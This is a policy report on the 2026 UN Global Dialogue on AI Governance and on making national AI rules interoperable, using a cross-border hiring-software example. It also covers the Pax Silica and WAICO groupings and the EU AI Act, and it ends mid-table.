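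- Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted citizens' panels, regional dialogues and reports of AI incidents to feed into the Dialogue's agenda and recommendations.

The suggestion Finlay reported looks the easiest to carry out because both bodies belong to the UN. The session ended without making anyone responsible for any of the three suggestions.

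The Partnerships Hub is an online collection of projects linked to the four clusters. The United Nations says it gathered more than 350 "commitments, announcements and initiatives" after its launch in May. Governments and other organisations submit projects through a form, and the UN features a selection on the Dialogue's website. Contributors can report progress through 2027, according to UN Cambodia.

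A ministry that needs to train regulators could use the Hub to find a partner. The Hub was also the closest the first Dialogue came to a follow-up mechanism, but it is voluntary and contributors report their own progress. In April the EU had wanted a check on whether governments respect human rights, which the Hub does not provide. The total of 350 entries also does not show how many were new.

### Criticisms and replies

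The first complaint was that people made speeches instead of talking to each other. EJIL: Talk! wrote that dialogues "are not concurrent monologues" and that the participants seemed to lack a shared understanding of the problem. The long list of three-minute national statements supports this criticism. Even the thematic discussions left little time for exchange. Jovan Kurbalija, who co-led the one on AI divides, counted 43 speakers and 12,084 words, or about 280 words per speaker.

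Finlay disagreed, telling the co-chairs that her group had "dialogued so much" that she could not cover it all. Her group, which discussed safety and interoperability, may have had a livelier session. In closing, López said she hoped for more time in future to hear from everyone.

Linda Bonyo of Lawyers Hub Africa, who co-led the human rights discussion, complained that visa refusals had kept African participants away, and named an AI worker who could not come. She estimated that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to attend, while some others in the room had spent only €200. She gave no source for these figures. The Group of 77 had already asked for travel support in April.

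The co-chairs did not mention visas in their closing speeches. On Monday, a representative of the Global Cities Hub had complained that local governments were not part of the discussion. López had replied that nobody had been excluded, that people could take part in person and online, and that this was only the first session. Her answer was fair with regard to invitations, but people who cannot get a visa have limited use for an invitation to Geneva.

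Others found the discussion too abstract. Iceland's president, Halla Tómasdóttir, warned that "principles without practice can inspire false comfort". Tammsaar replied in his closing speech that delegations had "moved past abstraction towards implementation", and listed national strategies, legal frameworks, protections for minors and training for teachers. These are concrete, but countries can do most of them without an international meeting. He also challenged participants to bring "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" to New York in 2027, which suggests he thought the Geneva meeting had produced too few.

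Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, warned that AI was changing every quarter while governance still worked on a yearly cycle.

According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), civil society groups, academics and companies criticised the organisers' preparations at a gathering immediately after the Dialogue. They asked for more transparency about who shapes the agenda and how the UN uses written submissions, and wanted affected communities to have more than a symbolic role. Aneja and Gupta were more positive, calling the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to international cooperation were closing.

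At the AI for Good summit later that week, Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, said agreement among 193 countries was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. If he is right, the EU's hope for a shared binding minimum will have to depend on treaties that countries have already accepted.

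At the same summit, the UN launched another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. It had no members from civil society or universities, which prompted an open letter of protest, and the American and Chinese governments were also absent. Stokel-Walker reports that the commission's task is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. It will not write rules, but its goals overlap heavily with what the Dialogue had just discussed.

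## How different AI rules can be made to work together

Many speakers in Geneva praised interoperability without explaining how to achieve it. The discussion on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on the morning of 7 July was more detailed. Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who co-led it, said the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to the United Nations transcript.

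On this view, the problem is mostly that when a company has evidence that satisfies one regulator, a second regulator has to decide how much of it to accept. Digital Watch's *WS #97 Interoperability of AI Governance* (2024) reports on an earlier workshop that divided the problem into legal, semantic and technical layers. Roughly, the legal layer is whether the law lets the second regulator accept the evidence, the semantic layer is whether both regulators mean the same thing by the words in it, and the technical layer is whether they can read and compare the data.

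The proposed methods range from agreeing on terminology to accepting another country's certificates, with each step requiring more trust.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Definitions from each framework | An agreed glossary | The same word stands for different duties |
| Comparable risk classes | Each country's list of regulated uses | A guide to which classes correspond | Some countries classify by use and others by sector |
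| Crosswalks | The texts of two frameworks | Item-by-item matches and gaps | The matches are too general, or one text changes |
| Common documentation and incident reports | Facts about a system and its failures | Files that several regulators can use | Companies protect secrets or have no duty to report |
| Common tests | An agreed method, test data and conditions | Results that regulators can compare | The test leaves out some users or differs from real use |
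| Mutual recognition | Confidence in foreign auditors and regulators | One audit or certificate that counts in several places | Auditors are weak, or the rules they check are too different |

Suppose a company in Singapore sells a program that ranks job applicants, and employers in Singapore, New York City and Germany buy it. In Singapore the company can follow ASEAN's voluntary AI guide, which Linklaters' *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance* describes as a flexible framework. Since 2023 New York City has required employers who use such software to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to notify applicants. In Germany the EU's AI Act applies. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an article from CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write the Act's technical standards, gives hiring as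 one of its main examples of high-risk AI.

### One word in three texts

Syed Ahmed of Infosys told the session that his company had tried to use an AI model to match different AI rules, expecting this to be easy. He said the model could produce a first, high-level match, but the specific duties did not correspond, even where the rules had largely the same intent. He gave transparency as an example, and the original texts support his general point, though not every detail.

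According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to understand its output and use it properly, and to come with clear instructions. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, so here the company owes transparency to the German employer. Transparency has a different meaning in Article 50. According to the Commission, that article requires AI systems to let people know that they are dealing with AI, and generated content to carry a machine-readable mark.

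ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, defines a system's transparency as making appropriate information about it available to the relevant people. Contrary to Ahmed's account, it defines explainability separately, as expressing the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand. The AI Act does not exclude explainability. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers from aai-institute, lists explainability techniques among the ways to meet Article 13 of the Act.

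ASEAN's original 2024 guide is mainly about telling individuals that an organisation is using AI, what part the AI plays in a decision and what data it uses, so that they can choose whether to accept its use. The guide treats explainability as a related but separate idea. In its later guide to generative AI, ASEAN (2025) accepts that these systems' outputs can be hard to explain.

For the hiring program, it would be a mistake to match ASEAN's "transparency" with the EU's Article 13 based on their headings. Article 13 covers the manual given to the employer, whereas ASEAN's guide calls for a notice to the applicant. The closest EU duty is in Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. A rejected applicant may also be able to ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision under Article 86, according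 to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

A glossary would not have prevented this, since each definition is clear enough in its own text. It would help more if each entry also listed the obligations involved, who has them, and to whom.

Standards writers also change definitions when they borrow them. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on quality management, *prEN 18286* (2025), takes its definition of "quality" from ISO but narrows it to meeting regulatory requirements, above all those of the AI Act. In ISO 9001, quality also covers what customers expect. A company that says it has a "quality management system" could therefore be using either definition.

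### What counts as high-risk

A science and technology adviser at the UAE's foreign ministry told the session that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk". The EU mostly classifies AI by how people use it. Where the US has an approach, it is largely voluntary and divided by sector, and some other countries require companies to register algorithms or label content. The same model can therefore be high-risk in one country, lightly regulated in another and subject to a filing in a third.

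The rules for the hiring program differ in the same ways on a smaller scale. The program is high-risk in Germany because it evaluates job applicants. New York's law has no risk classes and applies if the software replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Under ASEAN's guide, the company or employer judges how likely and serious the harm could be, then decides how closely people should supervise the system.

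Regulators could make these approaches comparable without adopting the same label. They would describe each regulated use by a few common features, such as who it affects, how badly it could hurt them and whether anyone can reverse the decision. The company could then use this guide to see which duties to expect in each place. Governments would still have to decide which uses to regulate, and better definitions would not remove their reasons for disagreeing about that.

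The European Commission published draft guidelines on how to decide whether a system is "high-risk" under the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). If companies need guidelines to apply this term within the EU, they will need at least as much help to compare it with terms in other countries' rules.

The UAE adviser also pointed out that oversight can be uneven within a country. A state may supervise AI in banking closely because it already supervises banks, but have no equivalent oversight in fields that no regulator is responsible for. She thought this easier to fix than differences between countries. It may also need fixing first, because a German regulator cannot exchange information about hiring software with a country where no authority deals with it.

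### Crosswalks and the arithmetic of a shared reference

A crosswalk compares the requirements of two frameworks item by item. Each line should show whether meeting a requirement in one framework satisfies its counterpart in the other fully, partly or not at all. The work grows quickly with the number of frameworks because each pair needs its own crosswalk. Comparing *n* frameworks takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, so ten frameworks need 45. If one of the ten changes, nine crosswalks may need revision. Adding an eleventh framework requires ten new crosswalks.

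The alternative is to map each framework to one shared reference. Ten frameworks then need ten mappings, an eleventh adds one, and a change to any framework affects only its own mapping. This approach reduces the number of mappings only when there are at least four frameworks, because three frameworks need three mappings either way.

The chief executive of Credal AI, an American software company, told the session about a similar problem that software companies had faced. Every AI system once needed custom code for each tool it worked with. The Model Context Protocol, a shared technical specification, then let any system connect to any tool that supported it. He said it had become the global standard in about 18 months because it was open and solved problems that developers actually had. But its first version lacked proper rules for authorising an AI system's actions, and developers had to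 add them later. A shared reference for AI law could have the same weakness on a larger scale, since everyone who relied on it would inherit its omissions.

Comparing laws through a shared reference would also lose detail. Suppose the reference contains the item "inform people about the AI system". Both Article 13's manual for employers and ASEAN's notice to applicants match it, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the manual satisfies the duty to notify. Errors also accumulate. If each mapping is right for 90% of items and the mistakes are independent, both mappings are right for only 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9). And if two laws share a duty that the reference lacks, such as consulting workers' representatives, the comparison misses it.

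Ahmed proposed going "2, 3 steps down" from the principle to the controls, the specific measures a company has to take. Controls are easier to compare. For example, the AI Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*. If another country required twelve months for the same logs, a company could satisfy both rules by keeping them for twelve. Ahmed wanted a common database of controls and the links between them, which others could build on. Like a shared reference, the database would reduce the number of comparisons needed, but it would lose less detail. Someone would have to pay for it and keep it up to date.

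Who sets the standards is also a political matter. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which develops AI standards with ISO, told the session that international standards link general principles to national rules and industry practice. It described its system as open to all, with one member per country. Pakistan objected that a small number of states and firms too often set the standards for trustworthy AI. Both claims can be true, because a member country may still lack experts to send.

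### What existing crosswalks have achieved

The United States and Singapore completed one of the first government crosswalks in 2023. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's media and technology regulator matched NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit. According to ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance*, they published the result to make both sets of requirements clearer and reduce the cost of meeting them. NIST has also published a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard with guidance on managing AI risks.

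The hiring company could use these tables to organise its risk assessment once instead of three times. But the frameworks are voluntary, so a match between them does not fulfil a legal duty in New York or Germany.

Japan is comparing the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct with ASEAN's guide. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese government adviser, told the Geneva session that the work had found some gaps but many more points in common, and that social or cultural differences could explain many of the gaps. The 2026 work plan from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications still lists the comparison as a task to continue. Neither side seems to have published a finished comparison table, so outsiders cannot check how detailed the matches are. The two texts are also easy to match because both are voluntary and fairly general.

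The Hiroshima code is a plausible shared reference for other countries. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared AI regulation across the G7 in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* and found a high degree of interoperability. In Geneva, Japan said about 70 countries and regions had endorsed the process's principles through its group of friends. But the G7 wrote the code for organisations that develop advanced AI, so it would be a poor fit for a small company whose hiring program uses simpler methods.

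EN 18286, Europe's first standard in support of the AI Act, has more legal weight. It covers the quality management system required by Article 17 of the Act, which is a company's procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its AI. CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, five days after the Geneva session, and the EU's Official Journal listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

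The listing gives companies that follow the standard a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators start by assuming that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Regulators can still act if the evidence shows otherwise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes this mechanism as central to the Act's standards.

The 2025 draft had one annex matching its clauses to ISO 9001 and another matching them to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can map the AI Act's obligations to their existing system. The Singapore company could therefore keep most of its procedures and add what is missing for Germany.

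However, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself bring the presumption of conformity. EN 18286 also covers only part of the Act, and European standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are meant to follow. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, states that delays in preparing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The EU has struggled to produce the technical detail for one law on time, and a global reference would need many more countries to agree.

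### Common files and incident reports

With common documentation, the hiring company would write one description of its program, covering its purpose, training data, test results and known limits. Each regulator would read the parts it needs. The AI Act requires the most, including instructions for employers and technical documentation with prescribed contents. New York requires much less, mainly the published audit summary. A file that meets the EU's requirements would cover many of the facts New York requires, but the company would still need to commission the New York audit.

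Confidentiality is the practical limit, because a company may give its home regulator details of its data and code but refuse to send them abroad. Datasphere Initiative's *Advancing Global AI Governance* (2025) describes an event where David Buckley of OpenMined suggested privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an auditor examine a system without seeing the developer's sensitive data. These tools could help with an audit, but not when a regulator needs to read the documents.

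Incident reports cover what happens after an AI system is sold. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. These include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or labour law, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which countries can adapt to their own laws.

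The EU and the OECD define AI incidents in similar but not identical ways. In the European draft standard, which follows the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD's basic definition also covers less severe injuries and disruptions. A regulator that combined reports from both without adjusting for this difference would think that countries using the OECD's definition had more incidents.

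Suppose an update makes the hiring program reject applicants with career gaps, most of whom are mothers. This would be an incident under the OECD's definition if it broke discrimination laws. The AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, and these can include breaches of rights. New York's audit law contains no similar duty, and ASEAN's guide cannot impose one. The UAE adviser warned that regulators elsewhere are not guaranteed to learn from one country's failure before it happens again. Employers in New York and ASEAN countries might therefore keep using the faulty version.

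Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, wanted incident reports to record who was harmed as well as which model was involved. A report on the hiring program that recorded only "error in ranking after update" would be compatible with everyone's database but would hide the discrimination.

### Common tests

A common test needs an agreed method and agreed conditions, and should produce results that different regulators can compare. Suppose the hiring program shortlists 80 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women. The selection rates are 40% and 25%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.625. New York's rules require auditors to calculate such ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. They set no pass mark, although under a long-standing American rule of thumb, anything below 0.8 is a warning sign.

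The company could include the result for women in its AI Act file as useful evidence, though it would not settle whether the program complies. The results for race would be harder to reuse, because New York's audits use American racial categories and many European employers do not record applicants' race.

Bisconti and Galisai say AI is difficult to standardise partly because its behaviour varies by chance, it depends on data, and methods for evaluating it are immature. A member of the UN's Scientific Panel from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, told the session that scores on standard tests are not enough for AI agents, because the tools, data and safeguards can differ with each use. She wanted countries to collect evidence from actual use too, and a trusted organisation to pool the findings while protecting confidential details.

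Her best example of cooperation was a joint exercise by the international network of AI institutes. Its members used a common method to test language models, with each country covering different languages, and then compared the results. This gave them evidence that no single member could have produced. The same approach would suit the hiring program well, since Singapore could test it on English and Chinese CVs and Germany could test it on German ones.

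Shared tests can still mislead every country that uses them. Buolamwini said that people from the global majority (roughly, people outside the white populations of Europe and North America) often made up less than 5% of earlier benchmarks that the field treated as gold standards. If ten countries had accepted those benchmarks, their results would have been consistent but wrong for most of the world's people.

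Celeste Saulo, the head of the World Meteorological Organization, offered weather forecasting as an example to follow. National weather services have exchanged data for more than 150 years, and they trust forecasts partly because they can check them against what happened. AI weather models fit easily into that system. AI hiring decisions are harder to check this way because nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Countries would have to agree on what counts as a fair result before they could agree on how to measure it.

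A definition often needs its own method of measurement. CEIMIA uses NanoDefine, a European nanotechnology project, as one of its four case studies from other sectors. The EU had defined a nanomaterial by the share of its particles within a certain size range, and the project developed reliable ways for laboratories to measure that share. The same approach is harder to apply to "high-risk" AI, which has no equivalent of particle size.

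Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, proposed linking regulatory sandboxes so that countries could run joint trials and share evidence. A Singaporean regulator might supervise a trial of the hiring program and send the results to Germany, where officials would test only what was different. According to the Datasphere Initiative, researchers had mapped 66 sandbox initiatives by 2025, but cross-border cooperation was still at an early stage.

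Sandboxes are also expensive and demand a lot from regulators and participating companies, especially small ones, according to speakers in Digital Watch's *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries*. Africa had 25 national sandboxes, mostly for finance, so linking them would not automatically help with hiring, health or education.

### Accepting another country's checks

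Mutual recognition can take two forms. In the milder form, Germany lets an approved auditor in Singapore check a product against EU rules, which saves travel and repeated testing and requires Germany to trust only the auditor. In the stronger form, Germany accepts a product because it meets Singapore's rules, so Germany must trust Singapore's law as well.

The AI Act allows for the milder form. Article 39 lets assessment bodies from outside the EU do the work of European ones if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. But this would not help the hiring company, because the Act lets makers of hiring software assess their own products, so there is no outside certificate for Singapore to issue. New York requires an independent auditor and would have little reason to accept the company's own assessment from Europe.

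Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* recommends mutual recognition agreements for AI certification once governments have agreed on definitions and ways of measuring. Agreeing on these first makes sense because a certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it. Speakers on 7 July gave no example of such an agreement already working for AI.

The other obstacle is a lack of capacity to assess AI systems. Pakistan's delegate said "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess", and warned that developing countries would have to accept safety assurances they could not check. Poorer countries would then accept certificates from richer ones but issue none that other countries accept. Training auditors is slower and more expensive than writing a crosswalk, but recognition is unlikely to be mutual without it.

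### The argument over one set of rules

Leonardo Cervera Navas of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI in the EU's own institutions, wanted countries to go beyond compatible rules by agreeing on some basic safety and ethical rules for AI and applying them worldwide. He compared AI to civil aviation, which is risky but works well because, he said, the same safety rules apply whether someone boards a plane in Kabul or New York.

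Brazil's representative, Eugênio Garcia, rejected uniformity, saying that interoperability "should not restrict the right of states to adopt their own regulatory regimes". Bogantes also warned against uniform rules, noting that 5G networks reached 70% of people in Asia and the Pacific but only 12% in Africa. Rules designed for countries with fast networks, plentiful computing power and specialist regulators would, in her view, reproduce inequality. But she was equally critical of countries that use their national circumstances as an excuse for systems that cannot compare evidence.

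The disagreement was not only between Europe and developing countries. Australia said a one-size-fits-all approach would not work. Bangladesh wanted binding obligations and more harmonised governance, as long as a few countries did not write the rules for everyone. A speaker from the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence called for a legally binding minimum in all countries.

Aviation also supports uniform rules less than the comparison suggests. The 1944 Chicago Convention set up the International Civil Aviation Organization, which adopts minimum standards and audits national regulators. Countries may notify it where their own rules differ, and they must recognise each other's certificates if the issuing country meets the minimum. The system therefore combines some harmonisation with declared differences and mutual recognition. Common rules also do not guarantee common safety. The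 EU has long barred all airlines certified in Afghanistan from its airspace, so it does not treat a plane from Kabul like one from New York.

Common rules are easier to reach for aviation than for AI, because governments broadly agree on what a crash is and that they want to prevent it, but they disagree about what makes a hiring decision unfair. Cervera Navas asked only for basic rules, a much more modest request than the aviation comparison implied, and fairly close to the shared baseline that others in the room wanted.

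It is harder to say whether such a baseline would be too weak. The UAE adviser feared that a single standard could produce a "lowest common denominator outcome" that would reduce innovation and possibly harm countries' national interests. She preferred to make only the most important components compatible. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the EU warned in its Geneva statement of a different danger, a "race to the bottom". Countries reach a lowest common denominator by negotiating one rule that everybody can accept, whereas a race to the bottom happens when they weaken their separate rules to attract business.

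A global minimum could slow that race without weakening stricter laws, provided that countries remain free to demand more. Stricter laws would be at risk if the minimum were low and countries had to recognise any product that met it. Germany, for example, would then have to admit a hiring program that had passed only the global test, and German companies would ask why they had to do more. Countries with strict rules therefore have good reason to support common terms and tests long before they agree to accept foreign certificates.

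### Costa Rica's minimum for 2027

Bogantes proposed a limited first package, which she called "minimal viable interoperability" (others usually say "minimum"). The name adapts a term from the software industry, where a minimum viable product is the simplest version that people can actually use. Before the second Dialogue in May 2027, she wanted countries to make progress on five things:

- shared terminology
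- comparable risk classifications
- consistent documentation
- interoperable incident reporting
- ways of evaluating AI in many languages

Countries would introduce these at a pace that suited their institutions and keep their own legal and development priorities. Mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates would come later, but she wanted work towards it to start.

Chatham House supported the plan and argued that small coalitions could start it, since the measures are "technical, not overtly political". It described the aim as "translation keys" between different sets of rules. That description fits four of the five measures. Risk classification is the exception, because calling a use high-risk usually brings duties and costs, and a government may resist a comparison that makes its law look lax.

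The plan's main strength is that much of the material already exists. ISO has a vocabulary, the OECD has terms for incidents, the Hiroshima Process has a standard questionnaire for companies, and the network of institutes has tested models in several languages. Countries could adapt this work in ten months much more easily than start new work. But most of it began in groups of richer countries, and Pakistan's complaint about exported standards would apply if other countries only received the finished versions.

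Bogantes also wanted future work to cover AI agents. Regulators would need to identify an agent, trace who had given it permission to act and withdraw that permission. If the hiring program began contacting and interviewing applicants by itself, a shared description of the model would no longer be enough, because the program's behaviour would also depend on what each employer had allowed it to do.

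By May 2027 the Singapore company might have one glossary, one main file and one incident form to work from, but the package would not make the program legal everywhere. The company would still need its New York audit and its own assessment under the AI Act.

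## Rival groupings and the EU's own law, summer 2026

Many of the governments that met in summer 2026 to discuss how to connect existing forums were also creating or joining new ones. Costa Rica joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI, less than two weeks before Bogantes proposed the package in Geneva. The EU and El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, joined at the same time. Nine days after the Dialogue closed, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

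### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025. The first seven signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and by August 2026 there were 25, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The group aims to secure every stage of the supply chain, from mines and energy to chip factories and data centres, so that members depend less on vulnerable suppliers.

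The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is not legally binding, commits its signatories to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". The US State Department called the group a "positive-sum partnership" and denied that it was meant to isolate anyone, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, describes the aim as a "political and material perimeter" around the chip industry. Elcano's description seems more accurate, since Washington chooses its partners partly to reduce its reliance on China.

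Ten new partners joined Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Participants in an expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised wondered what the group had to offer, because it had no public framework or roadmap. One of its few concrete projects is a digital system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals, which will start in Panama's ports and may later spread to other members.

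At the summit, 35 countries also signed a separate text on AI policy, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supporting a "pro-growth regulatory environment" for AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation, which is stronger than the statement's wording. The statement is about how governments should regulate AI, so it overlaps with the Dialogue much more than an agreement on minerals does. When the European Commission announced that it had joined Pax Silica, it mentioned only the declaration, not the joint statement.

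### Why the EU joined

When the EU made its April statement at the UN, its member governments were arguing about Pax Silica. Twelve days earlier, on 27 March, they had failed to agree on letting the Commission sign it, and on 16 April they still had no date for a decision, according to Agence Europe's *Pax Silica*.

France and some other countries wanted to know how the US Pax Silica initiative would fit with the G7. Some governments also feared that the United States would use it to divide EU members. In reply, the Commission promised the Council, which represents the member states, that it would maintain EU unity. Its statement said that cooperation would be "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy of the European Union", according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The Commission also planned to ask the United States to confirm that Europe could buy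 advanced chips without export restrictions. EU ambassadors approved participation on 3 June without discussion, Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026) reports.

The European Commission gave similar reasons in public. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the group will strengthen supply chains and "improve coordination among trusted allies and partners". Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU had to ensure the security of its semiconductors, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026).

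The EU plans to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, but Europe does not make enough advanced chips to fill them. EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) notes that even Mistral, France's leading AI company, trained a recent model on 3,800 American-designed Nvidia processors.

The French government, the loudest critic, called Pax Silica an attempt to colonise Europe and said it contradicted the EU's plans for technological sovereignty, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. The Commission had proposed a package of laws to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology on 3 June, the day the ambassadors approved joining. Supporters replied that Europe could influence the group's rules only from inside. In China's state-run Global Times, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) quoted Ding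 Chun, a Fudan University professor, who warned that membership could force Europe to buy more American products. That argument obviously serves China's interests, but it is close to the French one.

The dispute returned in November, when the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the terms used for superintelligence and risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Autonomy was one of the points the Commission had tried to settle before signing in June.

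### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies later that year. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026. WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai, whereas Pax Silica rests on a political declaration. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO's purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

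The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to 37 countries. The United States and all 27 EU countries stayed out, but two candidates for EU membership, Serbia and Georgia, joined.

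China presents WAICO as a way to help countries left behind in AI. At the conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, according to Fortune (2026). Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and suggested that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing free AI models. They also said that few African countries had joined, which is debatable, since the German broadcaster DW counted ten among the founders, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo joined two weeks later.

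China describes WAICO in terms that link it to the UN. Under the agreement, WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* in Shanghai (Beijing Review, 2026) supports the UN's development goals. Guterres attended the signing. But WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), so the General Assembly has no control over it. Caixin Global also describes it as part of China's ambition to lead on global AI standards. If WAICO starts writing standards, it will be doing work that ISO and the ITU already do.

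In October, China suggested that the EU join too. The Commission told national experts about the proposal, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026), an Azerbaijani report based on reporting by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. Regnier said on 23 October that the EU had received no formal invitation, EconoTimes reported. Both accounts can be true if China was only testing the EU's interest.

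### Whether the groups complement the UN or divide it

The Dialogue is a place to discuss rules, while Pax Silica is mainly about supplies and WAICO has so far offered mainly training and technology. Chatham House argues that the UN cannot compete with either group and should not try. In its view, the Dialogue can do most for countries outside the US-Chinese rivalry. Smaller coalitions could write standards on narrow subjects, such as detecting deepfakes, and others could adopt them later.

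At their June summit in Évian, G7 leaders called for countries to replace separate national rules on children's online safety with a harmonised and interoperable framework. In April, the EU had asked the UN to address the same subject. But the G7 framework was for advanced economies, and most of the world's children live elsewhere. The leaders also did not mention the group's own Hiroshima Process in their texts, though officials had updated it a month earlier.

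Several participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. They thought the United States and China might also adopt different standards for AI agents. That would be more serious fragmentation than an extra annual meeting, because an agent built to one standard might be unable to work with services built to the other. Companies and governments would then have to choose one standard or pay for both.

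The two groups also have more to offer than the Dialogue, which has no chips, models or money to give. Many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they could keep using the best American models, after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. China offers training and free models. A small foreign ministry with two people working on AI will probably send them to meetings where they might get something useful.

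Membership does not yet divide the world in two. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and even if the EU's signature makes every EU country a member of Pax Silica, more than 100 of the UN's 193 members belonged to neither in August. The division is clearer in technology, because the countries in neither group still depend largely on American or Chinese suppliers.

None of this directly contradicts the EU's April statement. The EU had asked the Dialogue to connect existing initiatives and never said that governments should avoid selective groups. In May it praised several such groups. Pax Silica does not bind the EU or stop it from supporting a forum for everyone.

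The EU did, however, help enlarge a new group of "trusted allies" less than three months after it named universality as one of its principles at the UN. It also seems to have given little thought to how the group would relate to the UN. The Commission obtained an explicit commitment that Pax Silica would not duplicate or replace the G7, but Agence Europe reports no similar commitment about the UN. Asking for one would have been easy. The EU probably saw chip supplies as urgent and fragmentation as a problem for later, which is understandable but hard to reconcile with the phrase "of utmost importance".

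### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's own law was changing in the same months. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts uses of AI by risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as chatbots.

| Category | Examples | Main rules | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
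| High risk | Hiring, credit scoring, marking exams | Risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
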